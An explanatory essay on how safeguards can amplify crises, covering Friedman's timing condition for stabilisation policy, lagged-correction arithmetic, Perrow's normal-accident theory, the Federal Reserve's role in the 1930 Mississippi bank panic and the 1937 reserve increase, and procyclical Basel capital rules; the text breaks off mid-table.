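# Regulators and safety systems that worsened the crises they were meant to prevent

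## How a safeguard can make a crisis worse

Central banks, bank capital rules, flood dams, emergency shutdown systems and security software exist to prevent failures or limit the damage, but they have sometimes made the damage worse. The harm can come from an institution withholding help it could have given, or from a safety device in action. During the panic of 1930, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta lent freely to banks in the southern half of Mississippi, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis held back from lending in the northern half, where more banks failed. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the reactor's emergency shutdown button, which sent control rods into the core, and the rods at first sped up the nuclear reaction near the bottom.

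### Terms and baselines

A safeguard is any institution, rule or device meant to prevent or reduce a failure, such as a central bank or a pressure valve. It amplifies a failure when its action, or deliberate inaction, makes the failure larger than it would have been under a stated baseline, and most of the difficulty in judging this lies in choosing the baseline.

Suppose a fire brigade takes twenty minutes to reach a burning house when a well-run brigade would have taken eight, and two extra rooms burn. The brigade saved most of the house compared with having no brigade, but lost two rooms compared with a well-run one. The lost rooms are a reason to buy a faster engine, not a reason to close the station. These two comparisons are easier to confuse when the safeguard is a central bank or a reactor protection system, because few people have a clear picture of what the world would look like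 without one.

Historians can sometimes judge what better operation would have achieved by looking at a similar safeguard nearby. In Mississippi, some banks had an active lender and others a passive one, in the same year and under the same state law, so comparing them gives some idea of how much harm the St. Louis Fed's restraint did. The comparison can't show what would have happened with no Federal Reserve at all, because both halves of the state had one. To estimate that, historians have to reason from a model or an earlier period. They also have to guess what people would have done without the safeguard, because people might have taken other precautions, as owners in a town with no fire brigade might build in brick.

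A policy is procyclical when it pushes in the same direction as the current boom or slump, and countercyclical when it pushes against it. A bank that lends more freely as house prices rise and calls in its loans as prices fall is acting procyclically, even if each decision looks prudent to the loan officer.

Common-mode failure means many units failing at once because they share a component, model, rule or update. If two alarms each fail on one occasion in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 occasions. If both run on a single power supply that itself fails once in a thousand occasions, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, nearly always because of the supply. Adding more alarms on the same supply cannot bring the rate below 10 in 10,000.

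### Friedman's variance condition

A safeguard with the right aim and no shared weak point can still do harm if it acts at the wrong time. In *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* (1953, reprinted 1966), the American economist Milton Friedman worked out how good the timing has to be. He was writing about government policy to steady income and employment, but his algebra applies to any attempt to offset a fluctuating disturbance.

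Let X be the disturbance, that is, how far income would stray from its normal path in each period if the government did nothing. Let Y be the amount by which policy moves income in the same period. What people actually live through is X + Y. Write σX and σY for the standard deviations of the two, a measure of the typical size of their swings, and r for the correlation between them. At r = −1 policy moves income in exact opposition to the disturbance, at r = 0 the two have nothing to do with each other, and at r = +1 policy reinforces every swing. Then

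Var(X + Y) = σX² + σY² + 2rσXσY

With no policy the variance is just σX². Policy improves on that only if the other two terms add up to less than zero, which requires

r < −σY / (2σX)

A negative r is therefore not enough, because policy adds its own fluctuation, the σY² term, and must offset at least that much of the original disturbance before it does any good.

If σX = 10 and σY = 6, the variance without policy is 100. At r = −0.6, policy reduces it to 100 + 36 − 72 = 64. At r = −0.3 the variance is exactly 100, so policy has achieved nothing. At r = −0.2 it rises to 112, so the economy would have been steadier without policy, even though policymakers offset the disturbance on balance. Policy at r = −0.6 is better than no policy, but much worse than policy of equal size at r = −0.9, which would reduce the variance to 28.

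The size of a policy matters as well as its timing. For a given negative r, the best choice is σY = −rσX, and anything more than twice that size raises the variance. A policymaker stuck at r = −0.2 should therefore act at a strength of 2 instead of 6, which lowers the variance slightly, to 96. Even with fairly good timing, a policy can be too strong. At r = −0.7, a policy with σY = 15 raises the variance to 115.

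Friedman believed that monetary policy in practice failed the test. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) sets out his reasons. An "inside lag" passes before the central bank responds to a disturbance, and an "outside lag" passes before the change in money growth affects business. Both lags are long and variable, so the central bank can't compensate by acting a fixed number of months earlier. Friedman also doubted that anyone understood the economy well enough to fine-tune it, and he expected politicians to press for measures with quick benefits and delayed harms. The historical record he compiled with Schwartz gives some idea of the lags. Over 18 peacetime business cycles since 1870, the growth rate of the American money stock peaked on average 16 months before business did and reached its trough 12 months before business did. These figures may overstate the true lag,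 because the growth rate of a series turns before its level does, which accounts for part of the lead.

As a rough calculation, if disturbances arrive as regular four-year waves and policy is an opposing wave that runs some months late, r depends on the lag. With the sizes above, 10 and 6, policy stops helping when it is just under ten months late. At twelve months, r is zero and the variance is 136. Real business cycles are much less regular, and a policymaker who could forecast them would start early. Still, ten months is a short time for statisticians to notice a turn in the economy, a committee to decide what to do and borrowers to respond.

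Carlson's *Rules Versus Discretion* (1988) summarises Friedman as claiming that discretionary management of money "actually amplified economic fluctuations". Bordo and Schwartz favoured Friedman's position, but the evidence they collected is more mixed. It compares discretion with another kind of safeguard, a law requiring the Federal Reserve to increase the quantity of money at a steady, known rate. Friedman's own simulation found that such a rule would have worked better than discretion between the wars. For the postwar years up to the mid-1960s, most studies found that discretion outperformed a rule of 3 or 4 per cent a year. Bordo and Schwartz suggest that the Federal Reserve may have learned from its mistakes. A study of nine industrial countries then found that the rule did better from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. All of these simulations make the large assumption that firms and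 households would have behaved in much the same way under a different policy. Together they suggest that, compared with a fixed rule, the same institution's discretion can reduce fluctuations in one decade and amplify them in another.

A textbook chapter, *Alternative Perspectives on Stabilization Policy*, contrasts Friedman, who regarded the economy as naturally stable and blamed bad policy for its large swings, with William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1951 to 1970, who thought it inherently unstable and wanted policy to counteract its swings. In the formula, they disagree about σX, the size of the economy's own swings. The smaller σX is, the more negative r must be for a policy of a given size to help. If σX is 10, a policy of size 6 needs r below −0.3. If σX is 4, the same policy needs r below −0.75, which few policymakers could hope to reach.

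### What delay does to a correction

Friedman's variances are averages over many disturbances. A single disturbance is enough to show how a late correction goes wrong step by step.

Negative feedback, the engineers' term for a correction that opposes the gap between a quantity and its target, does not always steady a system. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) shows this with several examples, including the cobweb model that the economist Mordecai Ezekiel described in 1938. Farmers plan next year's crop from this year's price. A surplus lowers the price, so farmers plant less, and the next year there is a shortage. If each surplus produces a shortage half as large, the market settles. If the shortage is as large as the surplus, prices swing back and forth indefinitely, and if it is one and a half times as large, the swings grow every year.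 In Ezekiel's model, prices gravitate towards their natural level, as Adam Smith expected, only when the combined response of buyers and growers is weak enough.

The same thing can happen when a deliberate safeguard does the correcting. Let x(t) be the gap in period t, and suppose an operator corrects by k times the current gap. Then

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t)

With k = 1.2, the operator overcorrects by a fifth each time. A gap of 10 becomes −2, then 0.4, then nearly zero. Any k between 0 and 2 eventually closes the gap, so a prompt correction can be much too large or too small and still work.

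Now let the readings arrive one period late, so that the operator corrects by the previous period's gap:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

The gap again starts at 10, but the first reading is zero because it comes from the period before. The operator does nothing, so the gap is still 10 in period 1. The reading of 10 now arrives, the operator subtracts 12, and the gap in period 2 is −2, slightly below target. The operator should stop there, but the next reading describes period 1, when the gap was still 10, so the operator subtracts another 12 and the gap goes to −14.

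| Period | Prompt correction, k = 1.2 | One period late, k = 1.2 | One period late, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 19.1 | −1.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 12.9 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | −10.1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0 | −25.5 | 0.6 |

With no correction, the gap would have stayed at 10. With the late correction at k = 1.2, the gap is larger than that by period 3, and by period 9 it is two and a half times its original size and its swings are still growing. At k = 0.5, the late correction overshoots a little and then settles. At k = 1 the gap cycles forever, and any stronger correction makes the swings grow. The same limit for the prompt operator is k = 2, so one period of delay halves it.

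That comparison favors the operator because it assumes that the gap would never have closed by itself. If half of any gap instead disappears unaided in each period, a gap of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With the late correction at k = 1.2, the sequence becomes 10, 5, −9.5, −10.8, 6.0, 15.9, and the swings keep growing. The corrections prevent a recovery that was already under way, even though each one opposed the gap shown on the operator's screen.

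Faster readings solve the problem, and so does a gentler response, but the gentler response takes longer to close the gap. In period 2 the cautious operator still has half of the original gap, while the prompt one has almost none. In a fire or a bank run, leaving half the gap open for two periods may be too dangerous. This is one reason designers of safeguards keep choosing strong responses, and why the quality of the readings matters so much when they do.

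### Perrow's "Normal Accidents" and the high-reliability reply

In the cases so far, one safeguard has acted on one quantity, but a power station or a financial market has many safeguards that act on one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow centred a theory of disaster on these interactions in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

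Perrow classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear on an assembly line, where a stopped machine leaves the next one without parts and everybody can see why. They are complex when parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Coupling is loose when there is slack and time between steps, and tight when there is neither. In systems with complex interactions and tight coupling, small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls the result a "normal" accident because it follows from the way the system is built, even though it may be very rare.

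Engineers usually respond to risk by adding more warnings and backups, and Perrow argues that this can create new kinds of accident. Each added device can break, send a false signal, or link two pieces of equipment that were previously unconnected. Ten components make 45 possible pairs, and adding two safety devices raises that to 66. Most of those pairs will never matter, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones will.

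PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on the American government's patient-safety website, gives a strong form of Perrow's argument, that in a complex and tightly coupled setting a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever people do to increase safety. This goes well beyond the claim that safety devices add interactions. A new valve may add three ways to fail and remove thirty. Showing that it left the plant worse off would require comparing the accidents it caused with those it prevented, and Perrow's two dimensions, complexity and coupling, measure neither. Perrow also did not regard every disaster as normal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which reviews his work for lessons about AI, notes that he attributed some catastrophes to serious managerial failures that the technology had not made inevitable.

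The best-known reply came from the University of California, Berkeley. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she began the work there in the mid-1980s with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and that the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, which run very hazardous technology at high capacity with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) grant in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that the idea of normal accidents appears to be as well grounded in experience as in theory. But they were puzzled that some organisations that should have failed by that reasoning continued to operate without failing.

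Their explanation is the way people in these organisations work. Staff worry about failure even when things go well, and they distrust simple accounts of what is happening. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, adds that they practise recombining familiar actions in new ways, so that they can improvise when no procedure applies. He argues that people and an AI system working together need the same habits wherever the stakes are high. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019), says the theory assumes that good design and management can make an organisation more rational than the fallible people in it.

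The two schools disagree most directly about who should be in charge. Perrow argues that an organisation must trade central control, which keeps everyone's actions consistent, against local control, which lets operators act at once on what they see. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the high-reliability answer, which is to let operators decide for themselves and use training and a shared culture to keep their goals the same. It also offers a way to reconcile the theories. On this view, an organisation can be highly reliable for years and still have a normal accident, because daily practice drifts away from the written procedure and reliability declines unnoticed until an unlikely event occurs that the organisation would once have withstood.

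Both sides' claims are hard to test. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and had no matching set of organisations that shared the same habits but failed, so it is hard to say that the habits produced the records. Some of their cases also have more slack than a reactor does, since a carrier can wave off a landing aircraft and have it come round again. Perrow predicts that something will go wrong eventually, which no run of safe years can refute.

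Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Perrow compares a system that has an extra safety device with the same system without it, and warns that the complexity the device adds may create more risk than the device removes. The high-reliability researchers take the device as given and compare a careless crew with an attentive one. Both can be right about the same plant. Which explanation accounts for more of a particular accident depends on details that no general theory includes, such as what the device did in its first seconds and what the operators knew when they switched it on.

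## The Federal Reserve in the Great Depression

Congress created the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in 1913, in large part to manage banking panics better than private banks had. Less than twenty years later, roughly 9,000 banks failed in the worst wave of bank failures in American history. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the Fed was largely to blame, because it could have prevented the collapse in the quantity of money but did not. Their view became so widely accepted that Bernanke, then a Fed governor, apologised to them in *On Milton Friedman's Ninetieth Birthday* (2002): "You're right, we did it. We're very sorry."

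Friedman and Schwartz argued that a better-run Fed would have stopped the banking panics, and that the private arrangements the Fed replaced would have kept the panics from growing so large. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### Bank runs and the lender of last resort

Banks lend out most of their deposits for months or years, but customers can withdraw their money at any time. A bank therefore can't repay everybody at once, even if all its loans are sound. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of the evidence on why banks fail, uses a simple model to distinguish banks that fail because of a run from those that would have failed anyway.

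Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90, holds $20 in cash and has made loans that will bring in $76. If the depositors wait, the bank can pay them all. If they rush to withdraw, the bank runs out of cash while it still owes $70, and a receiver takes over the loans. Receivers tend to collect less than a banker who knows the borrowers. If this one collects a tenth less, the loans bring in $68.40, and the last depositors in the queue lose money. Every depositor therefore has a good reason to withdraw early, even one who thinks the bank is sound.

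If its loans are worth less than $70, the same bank is insolvent and will eventually fail whatever its depositors do. If they are worth more than about $78, even a receiver could pay every depositor, so nobody gains by running. Between those values, the bank survives if its depositors expect it to survive.

A lender of last resort exists for banks that are solvent but can't raise cash quickly enough to pay their depositors. The English journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic rule in 1873, that in a panic a central bank should lend freely to solvent banks, against collateral and at a high rate of interest. If a bank needs $70 to pay its depositors and its borrowers will eventually repay $76, the central bank can lend the $70 against those loans and be repaid from the $76. If the loans are worth only $60, the same rescue postpones the failure and leaves the central bank with a loss. Much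 of the argument about the 1930s concerns how many of the failed banks were solvent but short of cash and how many were insolvent.

Before 1913, American cities relied on clearinghouses, associations of local banks that settled cheques among themselves. In a panic, a clearinghouse might suspend payments, which could leave depositors unable to withdraw cash for weeks. The stronger members then worked out which threatened banks were solvent and lent to them. The system did not always work. The historian Elmus Wicker, whose research Correia and colleagues review, found that the New York clearinghouse performed well in 1873 but not in later panics, because its members were reluctant to bear costs for the common good.

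The Fed was a federation of twelve regional Reserve Banks under a Board in Washington. Member banks could get cash for loans they had made by bringing them to their Reserve Bank's "discount window". But in 1930, just over 8,000 banks were members and nearly 16,000 were not (Richardson, 2013, *Banking Crises and the Federal Reserve as a Lender of Last Resort*). Non-member banks kept their reserves at larger banks, known as correspondents, and relied on them for emergency loans. They also counted cheques in the post as reserves, so two or more banks could count the same cash. These fictitious reserves probably made up more than half of the reserves that non-member banks reported.

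### Raising rates into a slump

The Fed first contributed to the Depression by tightening credit in 1928 because officials worried about speculation on Wall Street. A recession had only just ended, commodity prices were falling and there was no sign of inflation. By July the New York Fed had raised its discount rate, the rate it charged banks for loans, to 5 per cent, the highest since 1921. Between the end of 1927 and August 1928, the Fed also cut its holdings of government securities from over $600 million to $210 million, which drained cash from the banks. The economy peaked in August 1929, and production fell at an annual rate of 20 per cent in the two months between that peak and the stock market crash. Bernanke concedes that output was growing strongly by 1929, which may have given the Fed a better reason to tighten than the one Friedman and Schwartz emphasised.

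In September 1931 Britain abandoned the gold standard, under which a country promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. Speculators guessed that the United States would be next and exchanged dollars for gold, while American depositors withdrew cash from banks they expected to fail. The Fed responded to the loss of gold but ignored the bank runs. The New York Fed raised its lending rate to 2.5 per cent on 9 October and to 3.5 per cent a week later, the sharpest rise over so short a period in the Fed's history up to the 1960s. The gold outflow stopped, but 522 commercial banks closed in October.

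Some of those 522 would have closed anyway, since the rush for cash had begun before the first rate rise. Mitchener and Richardson (2025), in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, note that Bagehot's rule called for a high rate in a panic. The Fed followed that part of the rule but neglected to lend freely, as the rule also required. In terms of Friedman's variance condition, the Fed added to the swing it should have offset.

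The Fed also loosened policy for a time, buying large amounts of securities between April and June 1932 under pressure from Congress. The money stock then shrank more slowly, wholesale prices began to rise in July, and production followed in August. The Fed essentially ended the programme when Congress adjourned on 16 July, and the economy had relapsed by late in the year. Bernanke finds these episodes persuasive because the Fed acted each time for reasons that had little to do with current output or prices, such as share speculation, the defence of gold or pressure from politicians. He grants that none of them is conclusive on its own. There were only a handful, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the Fed had acted differently.

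### Withholding loans, and the banks that stood aside

Many Fed officials thought that lending to troubled banks in a slump was wrong in principle. The real-bills doctrine, which was procyclical by design, held that the supply of credit should follow the needs of trade and so should shrink when business shrinks. Officials also sympathised with Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon's view that the banking system could recover only after the weak banks had gone. Most of the failing banks were small and were not Fed members, which made it easier for officials to let them fail.

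Friedman and Schwartz also argued that the Fed did harm merely by existing. In earlier panics, large city banks had rescued smaller ones because an unchecked panic might have reached their own depositors. After 1913 the large banks expected the Fed to protect them and no longer saw the smaller banks as their responsibility. Bernanke adds that the large banks saw the loss of small competitors as a good thing. The Fed did not take over the role they had given up, so on this account the country was worse off than it would have been with no Fed at all.

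Richardson searched the Fed's own records and found that banks could suspend payments in the 1930s and frequently did. Scholars following Friedman and Schwartz had believed that regulations connected with the Fed's founding prevented this. Suspension often worked. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search newspapers from 1863 to 1934 and found 3,984 runs on individual banks. Of the runs that banks survived, 28 per cent involved a temporary suspension.

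It is plausible that the large banks stopped organising rescues, but nobody can know what they would have done in 1930 without a Fed. Clearinghouses were city institutions with a mixed record, and many of the banks that failed were small country banks far from any of them. Bernanke was confident that the old arrangements would have contained the panics however deep the slump. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people had reason to expect help from the Fed and mostly did not get it.

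### The Mississippi experiment

The evidence on the effects of the refusal to lend is much better. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) uses the division of Mississippi between the Atlanta Fed in the south and the St. Louis Fed in the north. The Atlanta Fed had responded to four panics between 1913 and 1929 by rushing cash to the affected towns and making emergency loans. The St. Louis Fed was a leading advocate of the real-bills doctrine.

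In a panic the St. Louis Fed limited its lending, and at times refused to lend even against loans that met the legal standard. When it did lend, it demanded double collateral, meaning the commercial loans that the law required plus an equal amount of government securities. A bank that was running out of liquid assets had to hand over $2 of its most liquid ones to get $1 in cash. Neither Reserve Bank designed its policy with Mississippi in mind, since the state was a small, outlying part of both districts. Few of the state's banks were Fed members, so both policies reached most of them indirectly, through the correspondent banks they borrowed from.

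The panic began outside Mississippi on 7 November 1930, when Caldwell and Company, the largest financial conglomerate in the South, collapsed in Nashville, Tennessee, and brought down banks that relied on it in several states. No Mississippi bank had links to Caldwell, and the state stayed calm for six weeks while its newspapers filled with stories of bank failures and fraud. On 19 December state officials closed three banks, one because of embezzlement and two because of frozen assets. The next day a larger bank turned itself over to the officials after its president died in suspicious circumstances. Within a week runs had spread across the state, and 49 institutions soon closed. Deposits fell by nearly 30 per cent in a season when money from the harvest usually raised them by 20 to 30 per cent.

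In the three weeks after Caldwell's collapse, the Atlanta Fed increased its credit to member banks across its district by more than $8.1 million, while the St. Louis Fed reduced its credit by more than $11.8 million. The table shows the share of banks in each Fed district's half of Mississippi that suspended payments, temporarily or permanently, and the share that closed for good.

| July to June | Suspended: Atlanta half | Suspended: St. Louis half | Closed for good: Atlanta half | Closed for good: St. Louis half |
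|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| 1930–31 | 14.2% | 39.5% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| 1931–32 | 14.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| 1932–33 | 7.5% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

In July 1931 the St. Louis Fed eased its collateral rules and began to lend more freely, and the large gap between northern and southern banks disappeared. In the year before the panic, southern banks had done worse than northern ones, partly because the main employers in two southern towns had shut down. So the northern banks do not seem to have been weaker when the panic began.

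The northern half of Mississippi had 167 banks in July 1930, and 66 of them suspended in the following year. At the southern half's rate, about 24 would have done so. Thirty-one northern banks closed permanently, compared with about 12 at the southern rate. If the two halves differed only in Fed policy, the St. Louis Fed's policy caused about 42 of the northern suspensions, about 19 of them permanent.

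Richardson and Troost devote much of their paper to whether the two groups of banks differed in anything besides their Federal Reserve district. Northern and southern Mississippi might have had different crops or kinds of borrower, so they repeated the comparison using only banks in a band of counties along the border, and then only banks within 50 miles of it. The gap remained. Bankers who wanted generous help might also have chosen to set up on the Atlanta side, so they looked separately at banks founded before 1913, when there was no border, and again found a gap. They also did not find managers or deposits moving from one district to the other in the 1920s.

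Differences in state supervision don't explain the gap between north and south, because examiners applied the same standards everywhere and rotated among banks throughout the state. Proximity to Nashville doesn't explain it either, since failures were no more common in the eastern half of the state, which lay nearer to the city, than in the western half. A hidden shock would have had to strike the north in December 1930, end by March and stop at a line that had no significance for farmers or shopkeepers. No such shock appears in seven newspapers or the reports of the state banking commissioner.

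The condition of the suspended banks supports the same conclusion. Examiners had rated the assets of 55 per cent of the northern banks that suspended during the panic as good, compared with 25 per cent in the south, though the southern figure covers only 12 banks. Northern receivers then had far more assets to sell, and by the end of 1933 they had recovered only 80 per cent of what examiners had first expected those assets to bring, compared with 99 per cent in the south.

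The damage spread to trade. Between 1929 and 1933 the number of wholesale firms fell by 34.7 per cent in the northern half and 18.1 per cent in the southern half. Richardson and Troost compared counties and found that each dollar of lending lost to permanent bank closures in the 1930 panic was associated with about $4 less wholesale trade a year. That size is plausible because a typical trade loan lasted three months, so the same dollar could finance four rounds of purchases a year. Lending frozen in banks that later reopened had no clear effect in the statewide comparison, so the 19 extra permanent closures probably mattered more than the 42 extra suspensions.

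Despite Atlanta's lending, one southern bank in seven suspended that year. In the simplest version of Richardson and Troost's statistical model, banks in the state failed during the panic at an average rate of 1.74 per thousand per day. The estimated rate would have been 2.43 without Atlanta's lending and 0.11 without any panic.

Jalil (2012), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, extended the test to the Atlanta district's entire border with four other districts that did not share its policy. His sample covers 1,461 banks in 356 counties. Over 1929 and 1930 combined, the suspension rate was 11.8 percentage points lower on the Atlanta side, or 16.6 points lower if he left out an area around Caldwell's collapse. He also divided the border into eleven stretches, and in the raw comparisons for 1930, Atlanta's side did better in only six. His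 Mississippi figures show more suspensions on the northern side of the border in 1929, before the panic. This does not fit well with the first row of the table above, though he used calendar years and different records. Still, his overall result makes it less likely that Richardson and Troost's finding was a coincidence limited to one state.

### Were the banks insolvent anyway?

Lending cannot save a bank whose loans have gone bad, and many economists think most of the failed banks were in that condition. Peter Temin compared states in a 1976 book and concluded that falling incomes and asset prices had caused most of the failures. Using data on individual banks, Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason found in 2003 that most of the banks that failed had visibly weak balance sheets, and that panics mainly hastened failures that were already on the way. If they are right, more generous lending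 by the Fed would have done more to delay bank failures than to prevent them.

Jalil points out that Calomiris and Mason's sample includes only Fed members, although most of the banks that failed were non-members, and that its balance sheets come from just two dates, two years apart. Richardson and Troost ran the same model on all Mississippi banks and again found that weak balance sheets predicted failure very well. When they added a term for the Reserve Bank's policy, the policy also made a large difference during the 1930 panic.

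The insolvency case has since become stronger. Correia and colleagues report that between 1865 and 1934, receivers of national banks, those with federal charters, recovered an average of 75 cents for each dollar the banks owed, and 72 cents if the bank had suffered a run. Estimating how many of these banks were solvent before the run requires an assumption about how much value failure itself destroyed. If it destroyed none, runs on solvent banks account for 8 per cent of failures before deposit insurance. If it destroyed a fifth of the bank's value, they account for 22 per cent. Among banks that suffered a run in the newspaper data, the weakest tenth failed 59 per cent of the time, while the strongest tenth seldom failed.

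These figures conflict with the Mississippi result less than they seem to. Nine out of ten Mississippi banks had state charters, so few would appear in records of national banks. The figures are also averages across seventy years, and Correia and colleagues find that at the height of the Depression more banks failed than their earlier balance sheets would predict. More than half of the northern Mississippi banks that suspended in 1930–31 did not close for good, as one would expect if many were solvent. The review itself cites Richardson and Troost as evidence that central bank lending works in a panic. It adds that banking crises without panics also do severe damage, because emergency loans do not replace lost capital.

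Panics also harmed the economy by reducing lending at banks that survived. Mitchener and Richardson estimate that between July 1929 and December 1932, panics led these banks to cut lending by $6.1 billion as depositors withdrew money. That is more than a third of the total fall in bank lending, and more than twice the $2.6 billion of loans trapped in failed banks. Counts of failures caused by insolvency omit this loss. Correia and colleagues, however, find that local manufacturing suffered only when runs hit banks that were already weak. A lender of last resort could probably have prevented some of the contraction, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much.

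### Gold, and the reach of the Mississippi result

The Fed had to keep enough gold to back its money, but in late 1930 this was not a serious obstacle to the whole system acting as Atlanta did. The country's gold stock was large and growing, and Jalil found that Atlanta's reserves held steady through November and December. Seeing cash arrive often calmed depositors before they had withdrawn much of it. During a panic in Florida in July 1929, the Atlanta Fed flew $1 million to Tampa, and newspapers described crowds thinning at the sight of money stacked in the tellers' cages. Banks repaid their emergency loans in 1930, and the Atlanta Fed made a profit on them.

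By October 1931 gold was leaving the country, which gave the Fed less room to ease policy. Some of the blame for that month's tightening therefore belongs to the gold standard, or to the Fed's determination to defend it. International comparisons support this. Britain and the countries that followed it off gold reached the bottom of their slumps in the third quarter of 1932, while France, which stayed on gold, did not do so until April 1935. Spain, which had never gone back to gold in the 1920s, had only a mild depression.

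Canada is a harder case for explanations of the Depression that centre on bank failures. It had no significant bank failures, yet its output fell about as much as US output. Friedman and Schwartz argued that Canada's fixed exchange rate had forced it to match the American monetary contraction, and that the shrinking money supply did the harm whether or not banks closed. Bernanke replied that Canada was unusual because it exported commodities and depended heavily on the United States. In a sample of 26 countries, he found that output fell further in countries with severe banking panics than in others with the same exchange-rate policy.

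The Mississippi comparison can't settle this dispute. Both halves of the state used the same dollar and lived under the same gold policy, so comparing them can't show the effect of the national contraction of money, which Friedman and Schwartz considered most important. It does give strong evidence that emergency lending helped and that withholding it did harm, relative to the neighbouring Reserve Bank's policy, in one farming state during about ten weeks of panic. Richardson and Troost leave open whether stopping the first panic everywhere would have prevented the later ones. Jalil's results give some reason for doubt, since Atlanta's advantage had vanished by 1931 even though most of the neighbouring Reserve Banks had not changed their policies. He thinks more of the troubled banks were probably insolvent by then.

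### The doubling of reserve requirements in 1936–37

Friedman and Schwartz also blamed the Fed for the recession of 1937–38, but this charge has held up less well. A reserve requirement obliges a bank to keep a set fraction of its deposits in reserve. By 1936 gold from abroad had left American banks with far more reserves than they needed, and Fed officials feared that the banks would eventually lend out the surplus and cause inflation. They used a new power to double the requirement in three steps, on 16 August 1936, 1 March 1937 and 1 May 1937, and a serious recession followed.

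Whether the increase in reserve requirements did harm depends on why banks were holding the surplus. A bank that must keep $10 in reserve and keeps $25 still has $5 to spare if the requirement doubles to $20. If the surplus was idle money, nothing else changes. But a banker who remembered the runs of 1930–33 might have wanted a cushion of $15 above the legal minimum, and would then cut lending to rebuild it. Friedman and Schwartz believed that bankers had done this. Fed staff had considered the danger beforehand and decided that it was small. They counted only 61 member banks, with about a fifth of all member banks' assets, that could not meet the last increases by moving deposits they held at other banks to the Fed. Even those 61 had government securities they could sell.

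Calomiris, Mason and Wheelock (2023), in *Did Doubling Reserve Requirements Cause the 1937-38 Recession?*, tested the two views with a comparison like the one in Mississippi. They matched member banks across the country, which were subject to the Fed's requirements, with similar non-members, which were not, and compared how fast their loans grew from 1935 to 1937. They found no meaningful difference on average. Member banks with little surplus did lend more slowly, but there were few of them, and banks with a large surplus made up for it by lending more. The comparison could miss effects that member banks passed on to the non-members that borrowed from them. But the national figures show no sudden rush for reserves, and the ratio of deposits to reserves barely moved between March and June 1937.

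Doubling reserve requirements was therefore probably a much smaller mistake than Friedman and Schwartz thought, and perhaps not a mistake at all. Monetary policy may still have caused the recession in other ways. In December 1936 the Treasury began to "sterilise" incoming gold, preventing it from adding to bank reserves, which then grew much more slowly. Calomiris and colleagues cite several economists who think this did more harm than the reserve requirements, and others who blame tax increases.

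## Bank capital rules that tighten in a downturn

In 1936–37, the Fed doubled the reserves that banks had to hold against their deposits. Since 1988, international bank regulation has relied mainly on capital requirements, which limit how much a bank can lend for each dollar of its owners' money. They are meant to make owners bear a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers do, but in a recession they can also push many banks to cut lending at the same time.

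### How the 8 per cent rule works

A bank's equity is the value of its assets minus what it owes. If it has made loans of 100 and owes depositors and other creditors 92, its equity is 8, and it can lose up to that amount and still repay everyone. If borrowers default on 5, the owners' equity falls to 3 and the depositors lose nothing.

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, agreed the first international rule on bank capital, known as Basel I. A bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight, added up the results and had to hold capital (equity and a few other items) of at least 8 per cent of the total, called its risk-weighted assets. The safest government debt had a weight of zero and so needed no capital. Every corporate loan had a weight of 100 per cent, so a loan of 100 needed 8 of capital. *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann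 and Wachtel, 2013) explains that this gave banks a reason to choose risky borrowers, because a loan to a shaky company earned more interest than a loan to a sound one and needed no more capital.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in January 2007, tried to correct this by letting banks with approved risk models calculate their own weights. The bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default in the next twelve months. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default, what share of that the bank would lose and how long the loan has to run. A higher estimate for any of these raises the weight. Banks without approved models kept a fixed weight of 100 per cent for companies with no agency rating. Kashyap and Stein (2004) expected the new system to reduce distortions in how banks priced different loans, but reported a recurring concern that it would worsen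 business cycles.

The concern arises because borrowers are more likely to default in a recession. Suppose a bank has equity of 8 and corporate loans of 100 at a weight of 100 per cent, so it exactly meets the 8 per cent minimum. When a recession begins, its model raises the average weight to 125 per cent. Risk-weighted assets rise to 125, and the required equity rises to 10. The bank must find another 2 of equity or cut its loans to 80. If losses also reduce its equity to 7, it can hold loans of only 70 without new equity.

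| Situation | Equity | Risk weight | Largest loan book allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 8 | 100% | 100 |
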